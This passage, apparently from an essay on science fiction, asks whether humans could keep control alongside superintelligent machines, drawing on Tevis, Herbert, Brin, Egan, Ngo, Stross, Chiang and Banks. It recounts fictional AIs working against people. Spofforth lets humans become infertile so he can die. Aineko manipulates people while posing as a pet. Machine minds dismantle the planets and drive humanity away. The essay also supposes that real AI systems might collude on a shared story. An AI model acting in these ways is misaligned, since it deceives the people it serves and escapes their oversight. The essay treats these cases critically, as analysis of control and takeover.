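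Walter Tevis's *Mockingbird* (1980) is a much darker story about machines that look after people. In a future New York, robots do the work while people take tranquillisers and avoid one another. Hardly anyone can read, and women have stopped having children. Robert Spofforth, the most advanced robot, runs much of what is left of society. He wants to die, but his makers designed him so that he can't kill himself while there are people to serve. He knows that the tranquillisers are making people infertile, and he lets this continue because he will be able to die once the last human is dead.

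Spofforth's makers controlled what he could do but not what he wanted. That could easily happen outside a novel, since forbidding a machine to do something is simpler than making it content with the rule. Banks's AIs, by contrast, are free to avoid people entirely, so those that stay presumably want to.

The people in *Mockingbird* could not have stopped Spofforth, because they had lost the skills to find out what he was doing. The plot depends on Paul Bentley, who teaches himself to read and starts asking questions. Even a machine that isn't very clever could rule people who can't read the label on their own medicine, since they have little chance of noticing that the medicine is harming them. Literacy would not, however, make anyone a match for a superintelligent machine.

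### People who ban thinking machines

In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people destroyed all thinking machines thousands of years before the story begins, and their religion still forbids building them. People called mentats train their minds to do the work of computers. Pilots use a drug called spice to foresee a safe route between the stars, and the Bene Gesserit, an order of women, train themselves to detect lies and control other people with their voices.

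Early in the novel, one of these women explains the ban to a boy called Paul Atreides. She says people handed their thinking over to machines hoping to become free, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. In her account the danger came from the machines' owners, which is also the danger Tom Davidson fears most if AI systems do as they are told.

A ban like this would last only if people resisted the temptation to cheat. In Herbert's fiction, religious horror enforces the ban, but not completely. The planet Ix grows rich by building machines close to what the ban forbids, and in the later novels its engineers develop a device that can replace the pilots. Real governments would face the same temptation without a shared religion to restrain them.

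The mentats are valuable only because nobody may own a computer. Training can greatly improve memory and calculation, but the best human calculator is far slower than a cheap phone. Mentats could therefore help a society cope with a ban, but could not help people compete with AI systems if the ban failed. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to halt AI development and then make people smarter, although they hope those people will eventually make superintelligence safe to build.

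Under the ban, an emperor and a few noble families rule, not ordinary people, and the mentats work for those rulers. Thufir Hawat, the mentat who serves Paul's family, wrongly suspects Paul's mother of treason because their enemies have planted false clues. When those enemies capture him, they secretly poison him and put the antidote in his food, so he will die if he leaves. An implant could put an enhanced person in a similar position if only one company could maintain it.

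Heath thinks Herbert's society makes no sense, because feudal lords could not produce energy weapons and such weapons would soon undermine feudalism. He is probably right that technology limits which societies are possible. But some monarchies today have kept power with the help of oil money and imported weapons, and Herbert's nobles similarly depend on a single precious resource. Unlike Herbert's nobles, though, oil monarchies can buy their weapons from industrial countries with quite different governments.

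Herbert wrote in his essay *Dune Genesis* (1980) that superheroes are disastrous for humanity, and Paul is his example. The Bene Gesserit have spent generations breeding people to produce a man with extraordinary powers whom they could control. Paul arrives a generation early, also has mentat training, and escapes their control. He overthrows the emperor, and his followers then kill billions in his name. A society without AI can still lose its balance of power to one enhanced man, and the people who planned the enhancement may be unable to stop him.

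### People who change to keep up

Brin's fiction is more hopeful about enhancement. In "Stones of Significance", the narrator has gained almost godlike powers by joining his human mind to machines. He runs simulated worlds with billions of inhabitants, and an activist wants him to recognise their rights. If the human part of him still decides what the machine parts do, people have kept power in this future. But the simulated people depend on his goodwill, just as people in the Culture depend on the Minds. The story gives a good reason not to judge enhancement only by whether it protects the enhanced.

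Brin's novel *Existence* (2012) comes closer to his proposal that rivals should denounce one another. Alien crystals arrive on Earth carrying the uploaded minds of many species. They offer humanity a similar immortality if it builds and launches more crystals. A second crystal accuses the first of lying. People, AI systems and a badly injured journalist who has become a cyborg help work out that the offer works like a chain letter and can ruin the civilisations that pass it on.

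The crystals expose one another because each wants humanity's help. This supports the point that rivals need something to compete for, but Brin invented both the lie and the accusation, and real AI systems might gain more by agreeing on a story. The crystals also need people to build things for them, and AI systems that could build for themselves would have less reason to win people over.

Brin ends *AiLIEN MINDS*, his 2026 book on AI, with some extra pieces under the heading "We Get to Come Along! (in fiction, at least)". The qualification in brackets is fair, because his stories describe futures in which enhanced people keep their place but can't show how likely those futures are.

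Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) imagines three separate societies. The "fleshers" have biological bodies, the "gleisners" are conscious software in robot bodies, and the "citizens" live as software inside computers. They mostly leave one another alone. The citizens have no use for most of the Earth's surface, and the gleisners prefer space, so the fleshers keep their land without having to defend it.

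This could work outside the novel if the stronger groups needed very little. Present-day AI needs a lot of electricity, and the companies that build it want more. If that continued, AI systems and people would compete for the same land and power stations. Moravec's plan to reserve Earth for people has the same weakness, because it depends on superintelligent beings finding space attractive enough to leave Earth alone.

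The fleshers have also split up by changing their genes. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) describes how some have changed so much that they can hardly communicate, and how a group called the bridgers tries to fill the gaps with people of intermediate kinds. Each bridger can understand the next, so a message can pass from one end of the chain to the other.

Real societies might need bridgers if only the most enhanced people could follow AI decisions. But errors would add up as messages passed from one bridger to the next. If each of ten bridgers preserved 95 per cent of a message's meaning, about 60 per cent would survive. The people at the end of the chain would also have to trust everyone in between.

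In *Diaspora*, two citizens discover that a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars is about to wreck the Earth's atmosphere, and they borrow robot bodies to warn the fleshers. Some fleshers suspect a trick to make them upload. Most fleshers die, and others survive only by uploading. Living apart from the citizens had protected the fleshers from being ruled, but it also left them with no good way to check a warning from people who understood far more than they did.

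The citizens have a different problem, which is that their goals can drift over very long periods. They can run software called an outlook, which strengthens the values they want to keep. It might protect a person from losing her purpose by accident, but it would also make it harder for her to discover that the purpose was a mistake. If somebody else supplied the outlook, it would be a very effective way to control her.

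### One man's gradual merger

The most recent of these stories, Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025), also begins closest to the present. It follows a lonely programmer who reluctantly turns on the AI assistant in his glasses. He learns to read its messages as patterns of colour and shape, and buys a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. This "meta-self" attends meetings for him, tells him when he is being rude, and prompts him to ask out a woman named Elena, whom he later marries. The couple get brain scanners, and then implants that can write memories. Later they upload themselves and merge into one mind, which joins a larger group mind.

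Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes every step attractive. The meta-self is harsh with the man at first because it has learned from the way he speaks to himself. He records gentler messages, the voice becomes kinder, and he becomes kinder to himself. This is a good example of an AI tool that helps someone act on his own wishes instead of replacing them.

But the man's approval becomes weaker evidence as he changes. Near the beginning, the assistant predicts that he will look back on his current self with love. He does, but only after decades of living with machines that could influence his feelings. A company that wanted to make him obedient could make the same prediction and bring it about. The implant has safeguards that make him check every change to his memory two or three times. Whether he remains in charge depends on who designed those safeguards and whether he can still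 refuse the next change.

Near the end of Ngo's story, the group mind can't agree on whether to send colonists to the stars, so it temporarily splits to let each original member decide individually. This also protects the variety that Madison wanted in a large society, but only because the group mind agrees to split, which nobody could force it to do.

Billions of people in the story keep their bodies or upload without joining a group. Ngo does not explain what protects them. They seem to be safe because everyone with more power is happy and kind, which puts them in much the same position as people in the Culture.

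### People left behind

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family. The first relies on internet-connected glasses and software agents, and the second grows up with neural implants. As Matthews describes, implants lead to uploading, until eight in ten people belong to a vastly more capable society. Yet businesses run by software outpace even these enhanced people, developing a new kind of economy that nobody with a recognisably human mind can take part in. Their machine descendants dismantle the inner planets to build computers, and the remaining people have to flee.

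Only distance protects these people. The superintelligent minds need to exchange huge amounts of information quickly, so they prefer to stay close to the sun and to one another. People can live far away, where communication would be too slow for such minds. This is an ingenious reason why powerful minds might not spread everywhere, but it would be little help to anyone who wanted to stay on Earth. It might also fail if even one group of machines valued distant material more than fast communication.

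Many readers found the novel exciting, and Stross has tried to correct that reading. In *Crib Sheet: Accelerando*, a 2013 blog post, he pointed out that terrible things happen to most of humanity in the background. He also explained that the family's robot cat, Aineko, is a calculating superintelligence that looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate. Stross does not treat the novel as a prediction. In his 2018 talk *Dude you broke the future*, he compares the idea of an AI singularity to Christianity and complains that the singularity story keeps relying on the phrase "and then a miracle happens".

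In Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), the people left behind are fairly safe. The story is written as a short article in a scientific journal. Enhanced "metahumans" have moved so far ahead that ordinary scientists no longer make original discoveries. Instead, they try to work out what the metahumans have discovered, much as scholars interpret an ancient text. Some of the metahumans' inventions are useful to everyone. The metahumans show no sign of hostility, but ordinary people would have no protection if they became hostile.

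Chiang also considers why most parents might refuse enhancement. A treatment before birth could make a child a metahuman, but the child would need to share thoughts directly with other metahumans and would soon become incomprehensible to its parents. Preventing this contact would deprive the child of the only culture it could fully belong to. Nearly all parents in the story eventually decide against the treatment. Discussions of embryo selection usually assume that parents will want their children to be as intelligent as possible. Chiang's story gives a good reason to doubt this for very large changes, since most parents also want to be able to talk to their children.

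In Chiang's earlier story "Understand" (1991), two enhanced people check each other, but not for anyone else's benefit. Leon and Reynolds both become superintelligent after medical treatment. Leon cares mainly about beauty and knowledge, while Reynolds wants to save humanity by taking control of it. Reynolds kills Leon with a trigger hidden in Leon's own memories. Ordinary people have no part in the contest. A third superintelligent person might have joined Leon against Reynolds, but ordinary people would still have had nothing to offer any of them.

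Matthews notes that stories of this kind often divide people into those who get an upgrade and an underclass who can't or won't, and portray the underclass as "noble savages". This portrayal can make readers more comfortable with the division than they should be, because dignity doesn't return land to people who have lost it.

### What a story can and can't prove

A novelist can trace the effects of a change through a society much further than a policy paper usually does. Heath's example is the slap-drone, a machine that follows a murderer for the rest of his life and stops him from killing again. If slap-drones worked, the Culture would hardly need police, courts or prisons, and without those it would need much less of a state. Whoever controlled the drones would then have most of the power the state used to have, which an engineer trying only to prevent murder might not foresee.

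Stories can also expose assumptions that their writers don't defend. Roberts asked Banks what stopped the Culture from being a utopia for some people at others' expense. Banks replied that it had no such victims, because machines too simple to suffer did all the unpleasant work. This assumes that no job requires a machine that can suffer. If some did, the Culture would need either volunteers or slaves to do them.

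Even many consistent novels could not show that an arrangement is stable. Banks kept the Minds kind for nine books because he chose to. Unlike someone running an experiment, a novelist can revise any outcome that surprises him. Even a novelist who tries hard to be realistic can overlook a flaw that an opponent with a real interest in winning would quickly find.

A detailed plot can also make an unlikely future seem probable. In a well-known study from 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second event could not happen without the first. If a plot depends on ten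 steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole plot has only about an 11 per cent chance:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Stories also need characters whose choices matter. A novel in which the Minds had already solved everything would be dull, so Banks writes mostly about spies, mercenaries and misfits at the edges of the Culture. Readers therefore see people making a difference far more often than the Culture's ordinary citizens would. The same need probably explains why one man in *Mockingbird* can begin to change his world by learning to read.

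Superintelligent characters are especially hard to write because the author is not superintelligent. Matthews argues that writers have to imagine alien and artificial minds by abstracting from human experience. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) finds that the Minds resemble humans in several ways, including their highly developed emotions. Readers may trust the Minds because they recognise jokes, guilt and affection in them. A real AI system could imitate all three without being kind, as the robot cat Aineko does in Charles Stross's *Accelerando*.

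Fiction may still affect what people try to build. Elon Musk has used Banks's term "neural lace" for an implant that links brains to computers, and SpaceX has named ships after the Culture's starships. The Culture is a society without money or private property, and Banks told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism. An entrepreneur can copy the implant without the politics, but the implant isn't what keeps people safe in the novels.
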